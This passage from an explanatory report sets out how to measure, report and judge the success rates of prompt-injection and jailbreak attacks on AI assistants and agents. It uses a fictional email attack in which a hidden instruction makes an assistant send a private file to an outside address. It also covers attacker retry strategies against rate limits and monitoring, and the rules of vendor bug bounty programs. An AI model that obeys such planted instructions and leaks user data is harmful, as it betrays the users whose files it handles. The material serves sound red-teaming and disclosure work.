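The email attack is easier to grade than most jailbreaks because the researcher controls the outside address and can check whether the file arrived. The researcher still has to decide how to count attempts that ended with a request for permission. If 100 attempts produced 30 leaks and 20 such requests, the success rate is 30% if only leaks count and 50% if the requests count too. With a 50% threshold, that choice could change the report's outcome.

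### Attempts that share an account or session

The Wilson formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the next. Starting a new session for each attempt helps, but sessions on the same account can still share memory, files or an experimental feature that the vendor has turned on for some users. If the attack works once on such an account, it is more likely to work there again.

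Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if attempts on the same account are no more alike than attempts on different ones, and 1 if all attempts on an account have the same outcome. If the researcher makes m attempts on each account, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a researcher makes 50 attempts, 10 on each of five accounts, and the correlation between attempts on the same account is 0.3. Dividing 50 by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, gives about 13.5, so the 50 attempts carry about as much information as 13.5 independent ones.

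If 15 of the 50 attempts succeed, the ordinary Wilson interval is 19% to 44%, which excludes 50%. Using the effective sample size of 13.5 instead of 50 widens the interval to about 12% to 56%, which includes 50%. The corrected interval is only approximate, partly because five accounts are too few to estimate the correlation well. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped data and found that the standard correction for grouping still gave unreliable intervals when samples were small.

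More attempts on the same five accounts would help very little. Even 1,000 attempts on each would be equivalent to fewer than 17 independent attempts. Spreading the same 50 attempts across more accounts is much better. Two attempts on each of 25 accounts are equivalent to about 38 independent attempts, and one on each of 50 accounts is equivalent to the full 50.

The effect can be large. Miller studied tests in which several questions belong together, for example because they concern the same passage of text. On one reading test, with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was about three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, the test gave about as much information as one with a ninth as many questions, all independent. On another reading test, the correction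 increased the standard error by only 10%. Miller's data concern questions, so they don't show how strongly attempts on one account resemble each other. A researcher can get some idea of that by reporting the successes for each account separately.

It is also worth spreading attempts over several days, because all those made in one afternoon may have reached the same version of the model and the same filters.

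### What to put in the report

Most reporting forms don't ask for enough information to check a success rate. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms and proposed schemes for reporting flaws and incidents in AI systems. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, had 53. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the location. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

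Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts. Researchers preferred short forms and the people who receive reports wanted more detail, so the form has six required fields and makes the rest optional. The required fields identify the reporter and the system, classify and describe the flaw, and give its impact and the time. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, "statistical validation metrics" and session identifiers, which a vendor can use to find its own logs of the attempts. A researcher can therefore submit a complete report without saying how many attempts the attack took. The example report describes the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon".

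*To Err is AI* (2024) says that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports on OLMo, an open language model, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Longpre and colleagues say that the participants prepared statistically valid reports through a dedicated platform, and that an independent panel mediated disputes.

For bug bounties, tianpan.co proposes that a report contain the input, the model version and configuration, the success rate and a transcript of at least one full success. One transcript is enough to show what the attack does, but the vendor can't check the rate without the failures. With all the transcripts, it can recount the successes, apply a stricter criterion, or find out whether some attempts failed because a tool broke. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to reanalyse earlier jailbreak results, but the existing logs weren't detailed enough, so they ran their own experiments.

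A report should also include a control, in which the researcher repeats the test without the attack. Kaur points out that a high success rate is weak evidence if the same procedure would score as highly on a safe system. If the email assistant sometimes forwards files without a hidden instruction, it has a different problem, and the attack may not have caused some of the successes.

The following is a fictional evidence statement for the email attack. The researcher has made 100 attempts on 20 accounts.

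| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A stranger's email can make the assistant send a private file to an outside address when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. |
| Dates | 28 to 30 September 2026, between 09:00 and 17:00 UTC each day |
| Configuration | Web version with default settings. The settings page showed the same model version on all three days. Memory was off, and the email and file tools were on. Users can't see the temperature, system prompt or filters. |
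| Targets | 20 test accounts belonging to the researcher, with identical emails and files |
| Attack | The full email is attached. The researcher settled on the wording on 27 September after 64 trial runs, which are not in the count. |
| Attempts | 100, the number planned in advance: five per account, each in a new session with the mailbox restored |
| Success criterion | The file arrives at the outside address, and the user has not approved the message. |
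| Grader | A script checked the outside mailbox after each attempt. The researcher also read all 100 transcripts and agreed with the script every time. |
| Successes | 30, spread over 17 accounts, with no more than three on any account |
| Failures | 70. The assistant asked for permission in 20, wrote only the summary in 48, and reported a file search timeout in 2. |
| Success rate | 30%. The 95% Wilson interval is 22% to 40% if the attempts are independent, and about 19% to 44% if the correlation within accounts is 0.3. |
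| Control | One attempt per account without the hidden instruction. The assistant sent the file in 0 of 20. |
| Attachments | All 100 transcripts, including the 70 failures, with times and session identifiers; the counts for each account; and the logs of the 64 trial runs and 20 control attempts |

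## What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

An attack that works 2% of the time will probably fail if the attacker tries it once, but an attacker who can try 100 times has a good chance. To work out that chance, start with the failures. If an attack succeeds with probability p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the chance of at least one success is:

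1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. It passes 50% at the 35th attempt.

The fictional evidence for the email attack fits the formula. The researcher made five attempts on each of 20 accounts, and the file leaked in 30% of the attempts. If every attempt had the same 30% chance of success, the file should leak at least once in 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the accounts. That is about 17 of the 20, and the researcher found 17.

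### When trying again doesn't help

Suppose an attack always works on 2% of accounts, perhaps because their owners have turned on an unusual setting, and never works on the others. If the first attempt on an account fails, every later attempt will too, so the share of accounts that leak stays at 2%.

Most attacks fall between these two cases, because some targets are easier than others but the outcome is certain for few of them. If target i has its own success rate pᵢ, the expected share of targets on which the attack succeeds within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The attack tends to succeed on the easy targets first and leave the harder ones, so repeated attempts add less in total than they would if every target had the same average rate.

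The table compares three sets of targets, each set with an average success rate of 2%. In the middle column, half the targets have a rate below about 0.2%, and about one in twenty has a rate above 10%.

| Attempts on each target | Every target has a 2% rate | Rates vary between targets | 2% of targets always fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 31% | 2% |
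| 100 | 87% | 39% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 61% | 2% |

If a report gives only a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2% to 87%. The vendor needs the counts for each target to narrow this range.

The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Someone who changes the wording after each refusal may succeed more often than any column in the table shows, because p rises from one attempt to the next.

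### What tests with repeated attempts have found

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is its term for prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task. Staff used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplaces with email, files, travel bookings and bank accounts. They gave an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ordinary job and placed the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read while doing it.

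The staff examined five attack goals, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and rose to 80% when each attack was tried 25 times. If every attack had worked 57% of the time in every situation, 25 attempts would have succeeded in practically all of them. Instead, the attacks seem to have failed every time in about a fifth of the situations. Their success rate there was probably low, since even an attack that works 12% of the time would fail 25 times in a row only about 4% of the time.

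Better attacks raised the success rate more than repetition did. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on some of the workplace tasks, then tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

AI developers have since begun to publish similar figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a prompt-injection benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan and several government institutes and developers. The benchmark developed from a public competition in which, by CAISI's count, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. For the benchmark, the organisers created 28 new scenarios and selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models.

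A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The comparison between companies is rough, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have extra safeguards.

Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trial and error, for a tougher test. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. In a third test, on web browsing, the model faced ten attempts in each of 129 environments. For each test, Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

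Figures for two earlier models come from press reports on their system cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, a strong attack's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts, and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards turned on, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

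The table sets these results beside what the formula predicts if every target has the same rate.

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt-injection benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
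| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |

The Opus 5 rows are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it acts, and without additional safeguards. Every measured figure is below the prediction, but repeating the attack still helped the attacker in every test.

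A single success rate doesn't show how successes are spread across scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 had almost the same success rate per attempt in the coding and computer-use tests, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario. The attack therefore worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in 2,600 attempts elsewhere. The other 13 scenarios may still be vulnerable, because the Wilson interval for 0 successes in 200 attempts at each one extends to 1.9%.

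The success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes, which check what an agent reads for hidden instructions, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in coding scenarios fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%. But the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 of 40. The rise may be due to chance, because a few extra successes in new scenarios are enough to cause it.

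Later Anthropic models may do better. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 shows it matching or beating Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. Few other companies have published comparable figures. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found results for repeated attempts only in Anthropic's. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

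### Why the curves flatten

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar pattern in jailbreaks. It tested an attack that sends many randomly varied versions of a harmful request and needs only one to work. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose predictably with the number of attempts, apparently following a power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by ten always has the same proportional effect. Hughes and colleagues found no meaningful link between the variations that worked and the content of the request, and the models themselves couldn't distinguish successful versions from failed ones. This is roughly what one would expect if each attempt were a random draw, with different odds for each request.

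Unequal odds are enough to produce such a curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that averaging many individual success rates is a well-known source of power laws. Some researchers model the spread of rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and use 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. In the middle column of the earlier table, which also uses a beta distribution, 61% of targets survive 100 attempts and 39% survive 1,000. If every target had the same 2% rate, practically none would survive 1,000 attempts.

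But *Escaping Alignment* disputes that the jailbreak data follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the curve changes shape after very many attempts, and the paper attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test sets. A finite set has a hardest request, and once only that request and a few like it remain, their success rates are nearly equal and the simple formula applies again. Vendors should therefore be careful about extending a curve far beyond the number of attempts actually made.

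Repetition also multiplies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, an attack that never works will appear to have worked at least once on 63% of targets after 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which researchers repeated harmful requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% with a grader that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model as the grader, and 42% in an informal check by hand. The researchers think many of the extra successes are real but leave open how many are incoherent answers that happened to pass.

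Attempts must also differ from one another. Sending the same text to a fully deterministic system 100 times is equivalent to making one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in its main experiments.

The same paper describes how to use a long series of attempts to estimate the chance that a shorter one includes at least one success. Suppose a researcher has logged 100 attempts on one target, with 2 successes. The chance that 10 of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 19%. A vendor with the full logs can do this for every target and average the results, without assuming that all targets are alike.

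### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A vendor may test a few thousand requests before release and then serve billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test what would happen at a larger scale. They gave each query its own elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If users send n queries once each, the chance of at least one bad response is:

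1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate success rate for each attempt. If 1,000 queries each have a 0.01% success rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If one of those queries instead works half the time, the chance rises to 55%. A few unusually effective queries often account for much of the risk, so the average success rate in a small test can miss most of it.

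Jones and colleagues therefore studied how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. They plotted these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high, and the points lay close to a straight line. They then extended the line to estimate how effective the most effective query would be in a much larger set.

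For the main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is useful for judging whether a danger is remote, but too imprecise to decide whether an attack meets a particular threshold. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, and the forecasts depend on later queries resembling the earlier ones, but real attackers may change their approach once they see what works.

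Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query worked often. An attacker with thousands of weak prompts could be nearly sure of getting a harmful answer, although no prompt's success rate would come near OpenAI's 50% threshold.

### Attackers who can retry freely

A person attempting a jailbreak in their own account can usually start a new session and try again. If they need the forbidden answer only once, a low success rate mostly means a longer wait. At a 2% success rate, the first success takes 50 attempts on average. At 0.1% it takes 1,000, which a simple script can make.

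A vendor can respond with a rate limit, which caps the number of requests an account may send in a given period. With a cap of 20 attempts a day, an attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding within five days. An attack that works 0.1% of the time has only about a 10% chance in those five days, and takes 50 days on average to succeed. The cap is most useful against attacks that rarely work, as long as the attacker can't open dozens of accounts and the vendor uses the extra time to find and fix the flaw.

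Low rates are more reassuring if the attack works only on a few targets and the attacker can't choose among them. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, 200 attempts gained the attacker nothing in 13 of the 14 scenarios. But an attacker who could choose the target would pick the fourteenth, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time and 30 attempts would give a 90% chance of success.

Some prompt injections get repeated attempts without further effort from the attacker. If an assistant reads the same shared document every working day, an instruction hidden in it gets about 250 attempts a year. With a 1% chance of success each time, it has a 92% chance of working at least once. If the assistant's configuration makes it ignore the instruction every time, the probability stays at zero.

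### One attempt on each of many victims

An attacker who sends the same email to thousands of people may get only one attempt on each. The expected number of successes is the success rate multiplied by the number of emails that assistants process. If the rate is 1% and each success steals one file, the attacker can expect to steal 1,000 files for every 100,000 emails processed.

This total is the same whether every user has a 1% chance of losing a file or 1% of users always lose one. If the attempts are independent, the actual number of successes will usually fall between about 940 and 1,060. If all the users share a filter that has a 99% chance of blocking the whole campaign and otherwise misses all of it, there will be either no successes or 100,000, but the average is still 1,000.

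A low success rate means a low risk for each user, but not for the vendor that serves them all. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate in tests against an adaptive attacker as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic warns that one hidden instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

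The vendor would need a success rate below 0.001% to expect fewer than one success in 100,000 messages. Even if every test attempt failed, it would take about 384,000 attempts to bring the top of the Wilson interval down to that rate. In Anthropic's browsing test, none of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on, a setting that combines the probes with a second filter on the agent's actions. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 300 successes in 100,000 messages. But these were selected attacks in a test environment, and ordinary spam would probably succeed less often.

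Limiting each user's requests doesn't help here, because no user makes more than one attempt. The vendor has to recognise the email and block it. If it does so after assistants have processed 5,000 copies, the expected number of successes falls from 1,000 to 50. The vendor may take a while to notice the attack, because most failed attempts produce an ordinary summary and nobody complains.

### When failures raise the alarm

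Retrying is riskier for an attacker if a failure can expose the attack. In the email example, 30 of 100 attempts leaked the file and 20 ended with a request for permission. A request to send a private file to a stranger would alert most users. If the attacker keeps trying on one account until a leak or a request occurs, the leak comes first 60% of the time (30 out of 50).

More generally, if each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance a of raising the alarm, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is:

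p / (p + a)

If an attacker can keep trying until an alarm stops them, an attack that works 2% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding first when 10% of attempts raise the alarm, and a 67% chance when only 1% do. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts still has an even chance if the alarm is just as rare. A low success rate therefore means low risk in this case only if an attempt is much more likely to raise the alarm than to succeed, and if someone acts on the alarm before the next attempt.

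Anthropic has its recent models assess each conversation for potential harm after they respond, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. On Claude Fable 5, this catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If an attack worked 2% of the time and each attempt had a 78% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, the attacker would have only about a 2.5% chance of succeeding before losing the account.

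That is probably too optimistic. Anthropic's system only flags conversations for later review and doesn't block anything by itself, and with a reported false-positive rate of 1%, it would be unwise to close an account after one flag. An attacker who loses an account may also open another. With a 17% chance of success on each account, the chance of at least one success across ten accounts is about 84%. Detection attempts, like attack attempts, may also not be independent. If the monitoring misses a particular wording once, it may miss it every time, and the attacker can then retry as if there were no monitoring.

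## What bug bounty programs require

OpenAI publishes a minimum success rate of 50%, but only for one kind of attack. Microsoft, Anthropic and Mozilla give no figure in the rules of their AI bounty programs, and Google gave none when it announced its own. Most vendors ask for an attack that their staff can reproduce, without saying how often it has to work.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It accepts reports of problems that could cause real harm even if they don't meet the usual definition of a security vulnerability. One category covers text from an attacker that can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and make it do something harmful or leak the user's private information. The behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time" to qualify in this category.

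The program also covers agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI gives no minimum success rate for any of these. For the other harmful actions by agents, it asks researchers to show "plausible and material harm".

Some accounts of OpenAI's program apply the 50% requirement more widely. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* lists several types of risk, including account hijacking through a browser, before giving the requirement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as a condition for every submission.

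The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher has to make. One success in two attempts is a 50% success rate, but the 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from 9% to 91%. The announcement also doesn't specify whether the attempts should be on one account or many. An attack that always works on half of all accounts could pass or fail depending on which accounts the researcher and the triager test.

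The email attack from the earlier sections leaked the file in 30 of 100 attempts, so it falls short of 50%. The 20 attempts in which the assistant asked for permission don't count, because asking is neither a harmful action nor a leak.

OpenAI's program page on Bugcrowd has a more flexible rule. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, which quotes the page, issues must be "consistently reproducible", but OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher has to show that the result isn't "a one-off fluke". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* also reports that issues must be consistently reproducible, and says researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a severe issue if they recommend clear steps to fix it.

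The email attack could qualify under that exception. It leaks a private file that never leaked in the control runs, so the result is very unlikely to be a fluke. But the announcement says a prompt injection "must" work at least half the time and doesn't mention an exception. A researcher whose attack works 30% of the time therefore has a reason to submit it, but can't be confident that OpenAI will accept it.

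### Reproducible, but how often?

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of its AI assistant. The rules, as revised on 20 October 2026, require a flaw to be "reproducible on the latest, fully patched version of the product or service". For ordinary software, a researcher can install the latest update and test the attack again. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company can change the model or a filter without the researcher installing anything. The rule doesn't specify whether the attack has to work on the version current when the researcher sent the report or the one current when Microsoft tests it.

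Microsoft asks for the conversation ID and the attack vector (the route by which the attack reaches the victim). It generally doesn't pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, or for attempts to extract the system prompt. It may also refuse reports of a type of flaw if it is already investigating a broad fix.

The Microsoft Security Response Center's page *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* describes three quality levels for reports submitted before 20 October 2026. A medium-quality report needed a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack) that would "reproduce reliably within a reasonable period of time". A low-quality report had to contain enough information to reproduce the flaw, but its proof of concept didn't have to be reliable. Microsoft encouraged researchers to send these reports too.

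Judging reliability over a period of time can favour attacks that are quick to repeat. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and a script can make 100 attempts in ten minutes. The attack has a 99% chance of working at least once in that time, so a triager might call it reliable. If each attempt took an hour, an attack with the same success rate would probably look unreliable. Microsoft's example report concerns a flaw in Windows 10, so the company may not have written the phrase with language models in mind.

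A report of an unreliable attack could still earn a substantial reward under the older system. During a live hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft offered $30,000 for a high-quality report of a critical code injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. It offered $20,000 for a medium-quality report and $10,000 for a low-quality one. The revised rules for the consumer program have only two levels, $30,000 for a complete report of such a flaw and $3,000 for an incomplete one. If Microsoft treats a report with an unreliable demonstration as incomplete, it will pay 90% less than it would for a complete one.

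In the bounty policy it published on HackerOne on 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks for reproducible steps and gives no reward if a report "is not detailed enough to reproduce the issue". This rule concerns the detail of the report, so a precise account of an attack that works 5% of the time could meet it. Researchers must also confirm the flaw themselves and include a working proof of concept. If a report from an automated scanner or AI is false or purely theoretical, Anthropic may close it as Not Applicable, and the researcher then loses reputation points.

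If several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report it received, and only if staff can fully reproduce it. The policy doesn't cover what happens to the second report if the first can't be fully reproduced. If an attack works only intermittently, the first researcher could lose the reward because a triager's few attempts happened to fail.

It is also unclear whether the email attack would be in scope. Anthropic limits the program to its "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with the model's content and responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, in which a model's response can cause an ordinary data leak.

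Mozilla's program, 0DIN, rewards researchers for finding flaws in other companies' models and accepts jailbreaks. Its terms of 2 October 2026 require a flaw to be original, unreported and present in "the latest available model generation". This is looser than Microsoft's requirement of the latest patched version, because a vendor may update a model several times within a generation. 0DIN sets no minimum success rate, although one of its example categories covers attacks that "predictably" inject harmful or misleading data.

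Researchers can first send a short summary to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program, and its staff reply within three business days to say whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it could earn. Once the staff have the full details, they try to validate the flaw within two weeks, and they warn the researcher if a complex report will take longer. Because Mozilla doesn't run most of the models 0DIN covers, its staff probably can't look up the original attempt in the vendor's logs.

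0DIN's rules on duplicates also discourage careful measurement. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, 0DIN splits the reward between them. For a less severe flaw, the first report earns the full amount, the second earns half and the third a fifth. A researcher who spends a week repeating the attack on different days and from different accounts will get a better estimate of the success rate, but may lose money to someone who submits after three successes.

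Google's October 2025 AI bug bounty program brought several kinds of AI report under one set of rules. In announcing it, Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that Google had moved AI issues out of its separate program for product abuse and had already paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports. Their announcement doesn't give a success rate or a number of attempts. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says that Google rewards attacks that make its AI systems take harmful actions or leak sensitive information, including through prompt injection, but doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content.

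### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their general programs but pay for some of them in separate programs, which researchers have to apply to join. These programs test whether one jailbreak works on many different questions.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), researchers had to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation system. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to clear all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. It could give smaller awards for partial success.

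Getting a prompt to work on all ten questions is much harder than getting it to work on one. If a prompt has a 90% chance of working on each question, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of working on all ten in one pass. To have an even chance, it would need to work about 93% of the time on each question. A prompt that worked half the time on each question would work on all ten only about once in 1,000 passes.

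Retries would make success much more likely. If the researcher could try each question up to five times, a prompt that worked half the time would have a 73% chance of getting all ten answers. OpenAI didn't say in its summary of the program whether an answer obtained on a retry counted. The ban on triggering moderation may have limited retries in practice, since each extra attempt risked triggering it.

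OpenAI has changed this test. An earlier bounty for ChatGPT agent also had ten questions and required a clean chat, but its summary didn't mention moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, has five questions. A prompt that works 90% of the time on each question would clear all five in one pass 59% of the time, compared with 35% for ten.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that "reliably elicits policy-violating responses", whatever the user asks. "Reliably" seems to refer mainly to success across different requests, because Anthropic contrasts universal jailbreaks with ones that depend on a particular question. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biological questions and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The amount depends on how detailed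 and accurate the answers are, so a jailbreak that produces weaker answers may still earn a smaller payment.

Anthropic also reduces the problem of differing configurations by giving researchers free access to a copy of the setup on its latest and most advanced model. The copy includes the classifiers, separate models that screen for harmful content. Staff can therefore test a report in much the same configuration as the researcher used. But Anthropic says the copy reflects what is currently live, so the configuration may still change between the discovery and the test.

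The table compares the main requirements. For OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, it combines the announcement with press accounts of the program page.

| Program and date | Wording on reproduction | Numeric threshold | Version rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | "Reliably hijack" for prompt injection; "consistently reproducible" in general | 50%, for prompt injection and data theft only | An active product | Material harm, recommended fixes, and test accounts that belong to the researcher |
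| OpenAI GPT-5 biology bounty, August 2025 | One prompt must answer every question | 10 of 10 questions; no success rate per question | GPT-5 only | Answers from a clean chat without triggering moderation |
| Microsoft Copilot, October 2026 | "Reproducible" | None | Latest, fully patched version | Security impact, steps, attack vector and conversation ID |
| Anthropic security bounty, May 2026 | "Detailed enough to reproduce" | None | None | Steps and a working proof of concept |
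| Anthropic universal jailbreak bounty, March 2026 | "Reliably elicits" | None | Copy of the live model and classifiers | Detailed answers to a shared set of questions |
| Google AI program, from Kotsovinos and Flynn, October 2025 | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | In-product feedback for content problems |
| 0DIN, October 2026 | Staff must validate the flaw | None | Latest available model generation | Full details, with an optional summary first |

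### Vendors with no rules for AI flaws

Many smaller vendors don't address AI flaws in their disclosure rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists as suppliers of AI products. They found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI issues in their policies.

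The companies that build the models did better than average. Of these, 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws or included AI products in their scope. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. Piao and colleagues note that many of those platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

The researchers also found that policies placed prompt injection in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, and jailbreaks in 3 of 11. Programs will therefore often reject a jailbreak report as out of scope before considering how often the attack works.

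Piao and colleagues found that vendors who explained why they excluded a type of AI flaw most often said that it had too little demonstrable impact (eight cases) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Vendors cited lack of reproducibility in five cases, including a Meta policy that excludes issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". But in four cases, vendors with detailed AI policies would make an exception for an excluded issue if the researcher could reproduce it or had a strong proof of concept.

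The study also traced 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and 2025. The earliest came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded an AI product from its bounty. More than 57% of the changes concerned which products and flaws were eligible. Vendors seem to have spent most of their effort deciding what to accept, and much less deciding how often an attack has to work. The data end in August 2025, before Google announced its AI program and OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty, so the figures may understate current coverage.

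### Why a vendor might want a high threshold

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why it chose 50%. Vendors have explained why they want reproducible reports in general, but it is mostly an inference that the same reasons explain requiring a high success rate.

A high success-rate threshold saves time in triage. If an attack works at least half the time, it will fail five times in a row in at most about 3% of cases, so a triager can stop after five attempts with little risk of closing a valid report. At five minutes per attempt, that takes 25 minutes. To bring the risk below 5%, a 10% threshold would require 29 failed attempts, or about two and a half hours, and a 1% threshold would require 299, or about 25 hours. Google has described the difficulty of knowing when to stop trying, but it hasn't publicly proposed a minimum success rate to solve it.

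Vendors also want to filter out mistaken reports. OpenAI asks researchers to rule out a fluke, and Anthropic warns that it may close false reports written by AI. This concern is a better reason to require more evidence than to require a high success rate. If an attack works in 10 of 1,000 attempts and the same request without the attack never works in another 1,000, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. That result is much stronger evidence of a real effect than one success in two attempts, even though the success rate is only 1%.

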